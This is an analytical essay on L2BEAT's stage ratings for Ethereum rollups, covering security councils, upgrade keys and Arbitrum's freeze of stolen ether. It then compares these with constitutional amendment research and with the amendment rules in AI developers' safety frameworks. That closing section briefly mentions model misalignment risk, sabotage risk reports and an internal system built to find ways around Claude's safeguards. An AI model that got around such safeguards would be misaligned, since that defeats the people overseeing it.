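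Even a careful team would need to know p. L2BEAT calls such probabilities subjective and leaves users to judge whether a rollup deserves the trust its stage implies. It has been researching a separate framework for bug risk, where the main difficulty is reviewing the quality of audits across many projects. Buterin asked for audit and maturity measures for each proof system implementation, so that one assessment could serve every rollup that uses it. L2BEAT's ZK Catalog partly provides this. According to L2BEAT, the catalog covers proving systems with their trusted setups and on-chain verifiers. It helps show which rollups depend on the same verifier and would share its failures.

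Combining all this into the stage would not improve the ratings. While designing them, L2BEAT said their main weakness was being "linear, not multi-faceted". A single score for control and bug risk would give a careless team with good code the same rating as a careful council with bad code, though their users need different warnings.

A further gap is that much of a rollup's value may not rely on Ethereum's security. According to *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)*, only about 28% of the value on Arbitrum One and Base did so in the month it measured. The rest was in assets that came through outside bridges or that applications issued on the rollup itself. Even a perfect proof system and a thirty-day exit window do not protect the holder of a token controlled by an outside bridge if the bridge's operators fail.

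### Code that nobody changes

A proposed "BattleTested" label would address bug risk by marking code that has run unchanged for some months while holding users' money. It is simple to check, since the blockchain records every upgrade, and it doesn't require anyone to grade audits. But time alone is weak evidence of safety. A proof system with a steady 50% chance of failing each year would still survive six months 71% of the time, compared with 99.5% for one with a 1% yearly chance. Six months without a failure therefore shifts the odds toward the safer system by a factor of only 1.4.

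The record means more if the code guards a lot of money, because thieves then have a reason to look for bugs, and the easy ones probably surface early. A rollup with $1 million of deposits, like Shape, could run for years without attracting a serious attack. The label is also no guide to the future if somebody can replace the code. Shape's 3-of-8 multisig could do that in one transaction, ending the record, so a user would need to see the label and the stage together.

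L2BEAT's forum lists a thread from L2BEAT called "Ossification (announcement and call for feedback)", which was active as recently as 7 October 2026. Ossification usually means freezing a system's code for good. EtherWorld's *The Debate Over Freezing Ethereum's Core for Good* uses the word for ending changes to Ethereum's core protocol to make its behaviour predictable. Lopp's *On Ossification* sets out the case for ossifying Bitcoin, which is that it already does its job and even well-meant changes bring unnecessary risk.

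The ability to upgrade a smart contract is part of that risk. ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) advised developers against making contracts upgradeable, partly because the upgrade mechanism may introduce bugs. Buterin's model uses the same p for the proof system at every stage, so it leaves out this effect. Removing the upgrade mechanism might lower p a little, in addition to removing the people who could misuse it. For developers who did need upgrades, ConsenSys Diligence suggested limiting them to changes that can't harm anyone, for example by adding a 48-hour delay.

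Rollups face an obstacle to freezing that ordinary contracts may not, because most promise to run applications exactly as Ethereum does, and Ethereum still changes. As L2BEAT's *The Native Rollups Book* explains, each time Ethereum forks, or adopts new rules, a rollup has to upgrade its contracts through its own governance process. If Ethereum forked every eight months and each fork required new code, no proof system could run unchanged for more than eight months. A rollup that refused to follow a fork would keep its record of unchanged service, but applications written for the new Ethereum might stop working there. The native rollup proposal would remove this conflict for checking transactions by using a built-in function that changes along with Ethereum. Users would then depend on Ethereum's governance for that part of the code.

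## What the ratings have changed, and whether such scores predict anything

Very few rollups are close to freezing their code. In December 2024, according to Bankless, around 50 rollups and 70 other L2s held more than $50 billion. Most had no proof system. Six had a security council that met L2BEAT's conditions (Arbitrum One, OP Mainnet, ZKsync Era, Fuel Ignition, Kroma and Kinto), and small in-house multisigs controlled the rest.

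### The counts

In mid-June 2025 L2BEAT put a stricter definition into force, which it calls the Recategorization. A project now needed a working proof system on Ethereum to count as a rollup. L2BEAT reviewed all 136 projects on its list, and only 26 kept their L2 status. The later figures come from separate notices:

| Date | Count |
| --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 136 projects reviewed, 26 keep L2 status |
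| August 2025 | 8 at Stage 1: Arbitrum One, Base, Ink, Kinto, OP Mainnet, Scroll, Starknet, Unichain |
| June 2026 | 6 of those 8 still at Stage 1; Kinto and Scroll have left |

The last row tracks only the original eight, not every rollup. By late 2025, L2BEAT had rated Facet, a small rollup whose core contracts nobody can change, at Stage 2, the top of the scale. Aztec reached Stage 2 in June 2026.

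The drop from 136 to 26 reflects a new definition, and no rollup became riskier that week. L2BEAT changed other rules too, moving the requirement that at least five outsiders be able to submit fraud proofs from Stage 1 to Stage 0, so a "Stage 0" rating from 2024 and one from 2026 mean different things. Changes in the counts over time therefore mostly reflect L2BEAT's rule changes.

On 4 April 2026, L2BEAT valued the assets on all rollups at $30.64 billion. Two Stage 1 rollups held 85% of that total, Arbitrum One with $15.16 billion and Base with $10.79 billion. Instant upgrades without a proper council were normal among rollup projects in mid-2025, but on these two chains an instant upgrade takes nine approvals out of twelve.

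Growthepie, an analytics site, has its own "maturity" scale, which gives somewhat different results from L2BEAT's. *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?* (Seidl 2026), by a co-founder of the site, sorts 25 chains on this scale. As of 27 May 2026 five chains were in the top group, one in the next, nine in the third and ten in the lowest. The top five were all at Stage 1 on L2BEAT's scale. But Unichain, which L2BEAT had also listed at Stage 1 a month earlier, was in growthepie's lowest group, because growthepie also considers a chain's age and the size of its ecosystem. The page describes Stage 0 as the grade for chains whose proofs are not yet live, which has been wrong since June 2025, and ordinary users probably make similar mistakes if a specialist site does.

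### Rollups that changed their code

The best evidence that the rating changed behaviour is how projects responded to a deadline. L2BEAT announced its new Stage 1 principle on 29 January 2025 and enforced it from 31 July. By August, Base, OP Mainnet, Unichain, Ink, Scroll and Kinto had all made upgrades to satisfy it. OP Mainnet's upgrade closed a route by which the foundation and four bribed council members could have taken every deposit. Arbitrum had similarly raised its lower threshold from seven signatures to nine in 2024, after L2BEAT tightened its council rules.

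One redesign accounts for four of the six upgrades, because Base, OP Mainnet, Unichain and Ink all run on Optimism's software. Buterin, the most influential person in the ecosystem, had also pledged to endorse only rollups at Stage 1 or above, which gave the rating more force than its published criteria would have had alone.

### Meeting the wording

Some projects met the rule in ways that did little for users. The best-known case is Starknet's backup operator, which three council members would have to run themselves. Kinto and Scroll also relied on a few alert council members. L2BEAT presented such cases at a conference under the title "Golden Raspberry Awards Of Ethereum Scaling 2025".

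A requirement can also be met properly and still not help much. In a reply to L2BEAT's *Stages update proposal*, a commenter pointed out that Base had just raised its capacity to 150 million units of gas per second, while its forced transactions could use only 1.667 million. If Coinbase switched off the operator, everyone trying to leave would share about 1% of normal capacity, and fees would rise sharply. Base has forced transactions, as Stage 1 effectively requires, but the published criteria set no minimum capacity for them.

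L2BEAT describes a related attack in the same proposal. An operator that collects all the fees on its rollup can fill the blocks with its own transactions for free, because it pays itself. On a rollup that aims for 50 million gas per block, an operator with 1,000 ether could raise the cost of a simple transfer to 0.42 ether, well over $1,000 at the ether price L2BEAT assumed. The attack doesn't work where the price of forced transactions is independent of the rollup's own fees. L2BEAT left open whether the stages should account for it.

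Even when acting in good faith, a team with a limited budget and a published checklist will naturally look for the cheapest way to meet each requirement. A rater who wants to prevent this has to keep revising the requirements.

### Scroll gives up its council

Scroll had one of the more convincing councils. Its *Security Council Announcement* lists twelve members, with at most two from any one organisation, including two researchers from the Ethereum Foundation, the security firms OpenZeppelin and Zellic, and L2BEAT itself. Nine signatures were enough to upgrade the protocol. The council normally carried out what Scroll's token holders had voted for, but in an emergency it could act without a vote or a delay.

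In spring 2026 Scroll's *Governance Update* proposed dissolving its security council, arguing that the protocol's use of the council "over the past quarters" no longer justified the cost. If the council agreed, a Scroll Admin multisig would take over the rollup's main owner contract, the timelocks, and the contract through which token holders vote, within about ten days. Scroll said it still believed in security councils and would look for a structure "better adapted to current market conditions". The Defiant's *Scroll Moves to Cut Security Council and Trim DAO as Struggles Mount* treated the proposal as cost-cutting, alongside the removal of four paid roles in the DAO.

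Delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders, objected. One asked why Scroll hadn't considered a smaller or cheaper council, who the new signers were, how many had to sign, and whether any were independent. The same delegate asked why there was no on-chain vote on a change to who controls the core contracts. Another wrote that the decisions seemed to have been made already.

L2BEAT reported in an entry dated 1 June 2026 that a 3-of-4 multisig held by the team had replaced the 9-of-12 council and that the project "drops to Stage 0". Both thresholds are 75%, so the new multisig still passes the percentage test. It fails because four keys held by one team count as a single member, and a council needs at least eight. An attacker now needs three people from one organisation instead of nine people from about ten.

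Scroll's reasoning would count against almost any council. Councils exist for rare emergencies, so a team that compares its council's cost with how often the council acts will see a waste in every year without an emergency. Scroll had needed its council's emergency power as recently as May 2025, when a security flaw forced an urgent upgrade.

Scroll's post gives no figure for the cost, but Optimism's budget gives some idea. L2BEAT's *Monthly Updates* (2026) reports that Optimism's token holders approved 5.04 million OP, Optimism's token, for the year from July 2026, enough to pay thirteen signers and one lead 30,000 OP a month each. In the same period Optimism dissolved three other governance bodies to save on overhead but kept this one. Arbitrum's token holders have backed a plan, still subject to a binding vote, to lengthen council terms from one year to two and hold elections once a year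 instead of twice. This would make the council less of a burden on voters but also less accountable to them, and it would not affect Arbitrum's stage.

Money is tight across the sector. The Block's *Ethereum L2 ecosystem loses momentum as TVL drops to 2-year low* (2026) put the value locked in L2s at about $5 billion in July, the lowest since 2023, using a narrower measure than L2BEAT's. Chains built on fraud proofs held 96% of it. For a small chain such as Scroll, the penalty for losing Stage 1 was evidently smaller than the expense of the council.

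### Why teams keep control

In February 2026, six months after congratulating six teams on reaching Stage 1, Buterin concluded that rollups were moving toward Stage 2 far too slowly. Noda, writing on an infrastructure company's blog, dates the statement to 3 February and quotes him as saying that Ethereum's original L2 roadmap "no longer makes sense".

The Ethereum Foundation followed in March with a milder version. In *How L1 and L2s can build the strongest possible Ethereum*, Rudolf, Ma and Stark (2026) wrote that L2s used to exist mainly to make Ethereum bigger, and now exist mainly to offer features, customisation and "zones of control" that Ethereum cannot. They accept that an L2 may inherit only some of Ethereum's properties, provided its users can easily understand which ones. They write that L2s that want to minimise trust "should at least reach Stage 1" and pass the walkaway test,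 while those that want to be as close to Ethereum as possible should aim for Stage 2 and for becoming native rollups. The foundation has therefore endorsed a test that L2BEAT has only proposed. Its version is also a little stricter, because users must be able to leave safely even if the council fails, which can mean signing the wrong thing as well as doing nothing.

Teams and their defenders give three main reasons for keeping control. The first is caution. Seidl argues that proof systems are among the most complex software ever shipped, that a bug can cause total loss, and that teams retire the council only after the system has proved reliable. The second is cost, as at Scroll. Third, some businesses want control for its own sake. Rudolf and colleagues list compliance, private rules for including transactions and "granular control" for stakeholders among the things an L2 can offer.

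Buterin's probability model supports caution as a reason not to advance, at least from Stage 1, but that reason should weaken as the code builds a track record. Cost and compliance remain reasons regardless of that record. A bank that needs to reverse transactions on a court's order will still need to do so in ten years, however good the proofs become. Once the foundation accepts staying at a stage for such reasons as legitimate, the stages become more like descriptive labels than steps every project is expected to complete.

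### Who rates the rater

L2BEAT changes its rules in public. It usually posts a draft on its forum, asks for feedback, and announces the decision, with a grace period for demanding changes. It allowed six months for the Stage 1 principle and offered the same for the walkaway test. It also keeps a dated changelog, with six entries between August 2023 and August 2025.

The public consultation draws few replies. On L2BEAT's forum index, the eight threads on grading rules that were last active between October 2025 and April 2026 had six replies in total. Three announcements in 2026, including the one that shortened the challenge period, had none. Much of the discussion happens elsewhere. When L2BEAT explained why it had left the council-minority loophole open in January 2025, it cited "extensive discussions with relevant stakeholders", which presumably means the projects it grades. Consulting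 them is sensible, since they know their systems best and a rule that no project can meet changes nothing. But outsiders can't see which arguments persuaded L2BEAT or who made them.

L2BEAT also has closer ties to the projects it rates than a credit-rating agency would be allowed to have. Its income has come largely from grants and donations, including some from the Ethereum Foundation and Optimism's retroactive funding rounds. In *Real State of L2s*, its founder, Kiepuszewski, says the team has worked with essentially every L2 project and thanks them for their support. L2BEAT's *Publications* page carries near-weekly reviews of governance in DAOs in which it is "actively participating". L2BEAT made the rule that Arbitrum's threshold violated, judged the violation, waived the downgrade while the fix was pending and wrote the proposal that fixed it. It also had a seat on Scroll's council while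 judging whether that council was good enough.

Other raters have similar ties. Growthepie discloses grants and ecosystem support from Optimism and from EigenDA, which stores data for L2s.

A conflict of interest at L2BEAT matters less for most of the criteria, because thresholds, delays and the addresses with upgrade power are on the blockchain, where anyone can check them. It could do more harm when L2BEAT judges a council's independence, because L2BEAT itself calls the meaning of "sufficiently decentralized" "fundamentally subjective". That judgment is also the part of the grade that matters most for whether nine signatures mean nine separate decisions. L2BEAT did lower the grade of Scroll, a project it had helped to guard, which is some reassurance. Arbitrum's grace period is some evidence of favouritism, though the DAO did carry out the repair.

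### What the grade covers

A more basic criticism is that the stages grade a bridge most people don't use. *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)* measured traffic on the two largest rollups in 2025. The official bridge, whose contracts L2BEAT grades, carried 10% of transfer volume on Arbitrum One and 18% on Base. Of the addresses that moved assets, 99.7% on Arbitrum and 98.9% on Base used outside bridges. The proposed score gives a rollup zero at Stage 0 or 1 and halves the result at Stage 2, because the author doubts that a rollup with a security council has Ethereum's security. The author's company, Gelato, runs more than 50 L2s for clients and would benefit from a market for more Ethereum-aligned chains, but the traffic figures don't depend on that.

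L2BEAT's own April 2026 snapshot also shows that only a minority of assets had come over the official bridge, at $3.07 billion of Arbitrum One's $15.16 billion (20%) and $2.37 billion of Base's $10.79 billion (22%). The 2025 measurement found 28.0% and 26.5%. Part of the difference may be due to definitions, so it is safer to conclude that the share is between a fifth and just over a quarter than that it has declined.

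L2BEAT has responded by proposing a narrower grade. Currently, a rollup's stage can depend on its escrows, the contracts that hold deposits, if the rollup's own team wrote them. Linea planned to stake the ether in its escrow to earn interest, which exposes the deposits to penalties if the staking companies misbehave. L2BEAT concluded that no such escrow could meet Stage 2, even if Linea's proofs did. Facet had two escrows, one that nobody could change and one that a single key controlled, and L2BEAT kept the second out of the grade by calling it "external". To avoid such improvised exceptions, L2BEAT proposed grading only the channel that carries messages between the rollup and Ethereum, and assessing each escrow separately. The escrow that supplies the token used for fees would still count, because users who can't pay the fee can't leave the rollup.

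This would be more accurate but easier to misread. A rollup could be rated Stage 2 while the contract holding most of its ether was not, and users would have to check a second assessment to find out.

### The ladder applied elsewhere

In March 2026 L2BEAT asked for comments on a version of the stages for validiums and optimiums. These are L2s with validity proofs and fraud proofs respectively, but they keep their transaction data somewhere other than Ethereum. An operator who withholds the data can leave users unable to prove their balances, or challengers unable to prove fraud. The draft therefore adds conditions about who vouches for the data:

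- At Stage 0, an outside committee or another blockchain must attest that the data is available. The operator's word is not enough.
- At Stage 1, the contract on Ethereum must check the attestation before accepting a result. A committee needs at least five external members.
- At Stage 2, whoever attests must have money at stake that they lose if they lie. A committee with only its reputation to lose can't get past Stage 1.

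The rules about councils and exit windows carry over to validiums, and the code that checks attestations needs its own exit windows. L2BEAT warns that a Stage 1 validium is not equivalent to a Stage 1 rollup, because the operator and the data committee could still steal together without any council member's help. Using the same three labels for both encourages the confusion that the warning is meant to prevent. According to L2BEAT, this category held about $264 million on 1 June 2026, against $30.46 billion in rollups.

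DeFiScan, a separate project, has extended the stage ratings to financial applications such as lending markets and exchanges. Its reviews cover who can change an application's code, how long users have to exit, and which outside services it depends on, and they also assign a rating from Stage 0 to Stage 2. The rollup stages have no close parallel to the check on outside services. An application with no administrator may still rely on a price feed that somebody else controls, so DeFiScan's reviewers have to examine those outside systems too.

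### A Stage 1 council uses its power

On 18 April 2026, thieves stole 116,500 rsETH, a token representing staked ether, from Kelp DAO, a project that used an outside bridge. The loss was about $292 million. Early findings pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. About a quarter of the proceeds ended up as ether in an account on Arbitrum One.

Arbitrum's security council froze the stolen money even though Arbitrum's own code was working properly and the rollup's rules treated the thieves' account like any other. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council did this in a single indivisible operation. The council upgraded the inbox contract on Ethereum, adding a function that could send a message to the rollup in another account's name. It used the function to send a transaction from the thieves' account, which moved 30,765.67 ether to an address ending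 in 0DA0, and then restored the original contract. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the money.

Arbitrum's notice dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April. That is a day late, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on the 21st, and Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* gives 11:26 p.m. on the 20th. According to Traders Union, nine of the council's twelve members voted in favour, the minimum needed. One of them, Griff Green, wrote of "countless hours of technical, practical, ethical, and political debate". The Block quoted an X post in which Arbitrum said the council had acted with input from law enforcement on the thief's identity.

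The method is close to what the Oasis signers did in 2023, when they installed new code, used it once and put the old code back. Arbitrum needed nine signers where Oasis needed four. The Arbitrum signers debated for hours and sent the money to a frozen address rather than to a claimant. The affected account got no notice, which was even less than at Oasis.

Most delegates approved, several with misgivings. One pointed out that the power to impersonate any address was not limited to recovering stolen money, and that the council could add the function again for another purpose. Others asked for a written policy on when the council may bypass a vote, who may request it and what the council must publish afterwards. Arbitrum's rules had left those questions to the nine signers.

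The council moved ether from an account on the rollup without that account's signature, and it could presumably have moved any other token there the same way, including tokens that arrived through outside bridges. Outside bridges add a risk that the stage leaves out, but assets that arrive through them are still subject to the rollup's upgrade power.

At Stage 2 the council could not have done this. There was no error provable onchain, so an upgrade would have needed a 30-day exit window, and the thief would have moved the funds within the hour.

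### Does the grade predict use of the power?

Arbitrum's Stage 1 grade correctly indicated that three quarters of a council could override the code immediately, as happened in this case. But nobody could have told from the grade whether the council would consider a theft from somebody else's bridge its responsibility.

Rollups have too few recorded harmful uses of upgrade power to test whether the stages predict them. Ishmaev and colleagues found no hostile upgrade among 32 incidents in three years. The uses on record from 2025 and 2026 are Scroll's repair and Arbitrum's freeze, and neither harmed ordinary users. Both involved councils with nine-signature thresholds, so they fit the view that high thresholds prevent abuse, but they fit equally well with the view that rollup teams rarely abuse their power whatever the threshold.

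L2BEAT's logs for each project would allow a more modest test of whether rollups at higher stages replace their code less often or with longer notice. Even that result would be hard to interpret, because buggy software could lead a team both to upgrade more often and to stay at Stage 0 longer.

A rollup's current grade does not predict its later grade very well. Of the eight rollups at Stage 1 in August 2025, two were no longer at that stage ten months later. Someone who deposited money on Scroll because of its council had no assurance that the council would still exist after the next budget.

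### What constitutions show

Political scientists have studied the same problem with far more data. A written constitution includes its amendment procedure, and anyone can count the amendments, so researchers can check whether constitutions with harder procedures are amended less often.

Donald Lutz's *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994) contains the best-known index of how hard constitutions are to amend. Lutz broke each amendment procedure into steps, such as a two-thirds vote in one chamber, approval by a second chamber, a referendum or ratification by member states. He weighted each step, based partly on how often amendments had succeeded under different procedures in the American states, and added the weights to get the constitution's difficulty score. He compared these scores with the number of amendments per year in the 50 state constitutions and 32 national ones. Constitutions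 with harder procedures changed less often, and longer ones changed more often, presumably because a detailed text gives people more to amend.

Lutz's scores for amendment difficulty predict some countries' amendment rates poorly. The United States, Switzerland and Australia all score near the top of his scale. Australians approved eight amendments in their constitution's first nine decades, while the Swiss amended theirs more than a hundred times in a little over a century. Japan has not amended its constitution since it came into force in 1947, although its procedure is easier than any of these on Lutz's scale.

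In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton noted that published indices of how hard constitutions are to amend agree poorly with one another, which is a bad sign for a measure. They proposed that countries have an "amendment culture", a shared attitude to whether changing the constitution is a normal thing to do. They measured this by the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution. In their statistical tests, that rate was a better predictor of how often a constitution was amended than the formal difficulty of its rules.

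The past amendment rate may partly reflect rules and political pressures as well as culture. Countries often copy amendment rules from one constitution to the next, and the pressures that led to frequent changes under the old text may persist under the new one. Even so, a record of past use contains information that a reading of the rules does not.

George Tsebelis argues in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022) that amendment rules affect how often constitutions are amended. He scores a constitution by its veto players, meaning the bodies whose agreement an amendment needs, and by the majorities required within them. Strict rules prevent amendments, but a country with lenient rules may still not want any. Rigid constitutions should therefore cluster at low amendment rates, while flexible ones should range from low to high. A linear correlation would be weak in such data, so Tsebelis examines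 the spread as well as the average, and finds that rigidity does matter in democracies.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Ginsburg and Melton ask what best predicts how often a country will amend its constitution, while Tsebelis asks whether rules set a limit. A grade of upgrade power also describes a limit. If it works like a constitution's rigidity, unwanted changes should be rare at a high stage, but a low stage should be a poor predictor of whether they will happen. This fits the many Stage 0 rollups whose keyholders have stolen nothing. A rater who also wanted to forecast changes would follow Ginsburg and Melton and publish a team's history of upgrades, pauses and interventions next to its stage. Arbitrum would then keep its Stage 1 rating and also have the April freeze on its record.

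None of these indices measures capture, however. They count an amendment that entrenches the governing party the same way as one that corrects the name of a ministry. The standard cautionary example is Hungary, where in 2010 the Fidesz party and its ally won about 53% of the vote and just over two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution alone. *Disabling the Constitution* (2012), by Miklós Bánkuti, Gábor Halmai and Kim Lane Scheppele, describes how the old constitution required four fifths of parliament to approve the rules for drafting a new one. But two thirds could amend that clause, so the governing majority deleted it and in 2011 adopted a new constitution with only its own votes.

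## Who can amend AI safety specifications today

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has a safety policy with a weak point like the one in Hungary's old constitution. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models are dangerous too, an independent trust has to approve the risk assessment. But the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so it could remove the trust's veto even if the trust objected.

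No developer yet works under the kind of agreed mathematical specification that guaranteed safe AI would need, but developers publish looser rules. A safety framework says when the company must test a model, add safeguards or stop. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how a model should act. Nobody could check compliance with either as mechanically as a rollup's contract checks a proof. But both can be amended, so a rater can ask who approves a change, who else must agree, and how much warning everyone else gets.

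### Who approves a change

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The trust can influence an amendment through those directors but can't block it. The policy sets no voting threshold for the board.

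Anthropic must list the differences in a changelog and publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the rule doesn't require advance notice.

The officer who proposes changes to Anthropic's policy also interprets it and helps approve the models it covers. Staff who suspect a violation can report it to this officer or to an executive who doesn't work under the officer, and reports about the officer's own conduct go to a board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

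OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives the decision to fewer people. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. That decision-maker also appoints the group's members and chair and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's board may reverse a decision, but the framework sets no notice period, so the reversal could come after the change had taken effect. A rollup rater would record this as a single upgrade key, with a board that can reverse the key holder's decisions if it learns of them in time.

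Once a model reaches OpenAI's "High" risk level, the company requires several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. Formally, that is more people than it requires to change its rules about when it must stop training. In its policy's revision history, Anthropic (2026) describes a 2024 plan to require more than one person to authorise access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

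Neither company needs the consent of a government, a customer or another developer to amend its rules. Both publish their rules voluntarily, so neither breaks a promise by not giving outsiders a veto. But outsiders who rely on the rules depend on the company's continued willingness to keep them.

### Relaxing the rules without touching the amendment clause

Like rollups, the developers' frameworks have settings that can weaken protection while the main rules stay the same. The best-known depends on competitors.

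OpenAI added its version in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same help from another.

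According to Fortune (2025), the new framework split AI safety experts. OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but now it might release one at "critical" risk if a rival had already done so. Several experts still praised OpenAI for voluntarily publishing the update.

The duty to acknowledge an adjustment makes this route visible, but there is a less visible one in the ordinary procedure. When the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it may consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework doesn't require public acknowledgement of that step, so a rival's release could slightly lower the standard for safeguards without any announcement.

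Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Definitions are another setting. Several of Anthropic's strongest commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI progress runs at double the normal rate and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the difference.

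"Double" here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is a ninefold gain per year, from a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency. At double the rate, the gain in one year is 81-fold (9 × 9).

In July 2026 Anthropic settled an ambiguity in this definition. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a threefold gain per year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, since two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain. But the overall rate is the same as before, so under the revised wording the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic argues that a steady rate is a reason to expect the trend to continue, and that the threshold exists to catch runaway improvement. That is a fair reading of its purpose, but the same definition determines when Anthropic must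 delay a model and when it must send a heavily redacted risk report to an outside reviewer. The revision therefore also means that those duties would start later in such a case.

This kind of amendment is easy to overlook because Anthropic changed only the conditions under which several promises apply, not the promises themselves. Arbitrum's keyholders could similarly redefine a correct result by replacing one hash. Anthropic did publish the change and explain it at some length.

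A company can also change how it interprets the text without amending it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. Its framework requires safeguards for such models, including protections against misalignment (the risk that the model itself pursues harmful aims) when the company deploys them widely inside its own systems. Safety experts complained that OpenAI had not put these protections in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the extra protections apply only when cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time.

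In OpenAI's table of thresholds, those words appear in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. The experts' reading therefore fits the wording better, though it is not absurd to read a safeguard in light of the risk it addresses. No outside body could decide between the two readings. Five months later, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems after running for days on their own, which, as Fortune points out, looks a lot like long-range autonomy.

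Some of the rules are in separate documents. Anthropic keeps its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can revise without amending the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the old goals. One was to build, by January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around Claude's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic reported that it met the goal on 6 October 2026 and took it off the roadmap on 19 October. Roadmaps should drop goals that have been met, and the archive lets outsiders notice if a goal is removed for a worse reason. Anthropic has promised only to "strive to avoid" weakening goals because it can't meet them.

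Safeguards can change the same way. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it commits to keeping it or to reporting noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. It publishes these reports every three to six months, so outsiders may learn of a weakened safeguard up to six months after the change.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The largest amendment so far came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* withdrew a pledge that had applied regardless of what anyone else did. Version 2.2 (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

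The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the automated-research threshold, for example, it recommends that every frontier developer have security at roughly the fourth level of the think tank RAND's five-level scale. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects, close monitoring of its own AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports. The company writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

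Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold the model back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. It will then match or exceed those safeguards, and delay until it does.

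These conditions seldom apply. The second situation requires all the relevant competitors to qualify, so one careless developer releases Anthropic from it. If each of five competitors independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only 33% of the time (0.8^5). Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

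Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the existing amendment rule, under which the board approves changes in consultation with the trust but does not need its consent. Anthropic announced this change to its own rules on the day it took effect, so the public had no time to respond beforehand. Anthropic gives its customers more warning when it changes the rules they must follow. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that the company published a new usage policy in October 2026, over a month before it took effect on 12 November.

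Anthropic's record of past versions links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, the most important amendment. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a line-by-line comparison would not be very readable, but readers still had the least help with this amendment. Its changelog entry is two sentences, one of which is a link to the announcement.

Anthropic's first reason was a collective action problem. It argued that overall risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its second reason was that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and that asking for a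 convincing argument for safety would work better.

Critics replied that if the pledge had always depended on competitors, Anthropic could have written that originally. The old text stated clear conditions under which the company would stop, and readers took that commitment as unconditional. Moving to a conditional promise was a very large change, whatever its merits.

Another weakness of the argument from competition is that every developer can use it at once. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a rival releases a riskier model, and Anthropic is released from its duties if rivals are careless or close behind. If each company expects the others to use these clauses, each has a reason to prepare to use its own. But a company that keeps an unconditional pledge and drops out of the race may only change who is competing. The answer depends on whether a pause by one leading company would lead the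 others, or their governments, to do something similar. Nobody has tried it, so the evidence doesn't settle the question.

The timing is uncomfortable for Anthropic because it replaced its rules just as they were about to become burdensome. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, it announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required the company to set out the risks that a misaligned model posed and how it had dealt with them. Anthropic did not avoid this work altogether, since it also published the sabotage risk report it had promised for such models.

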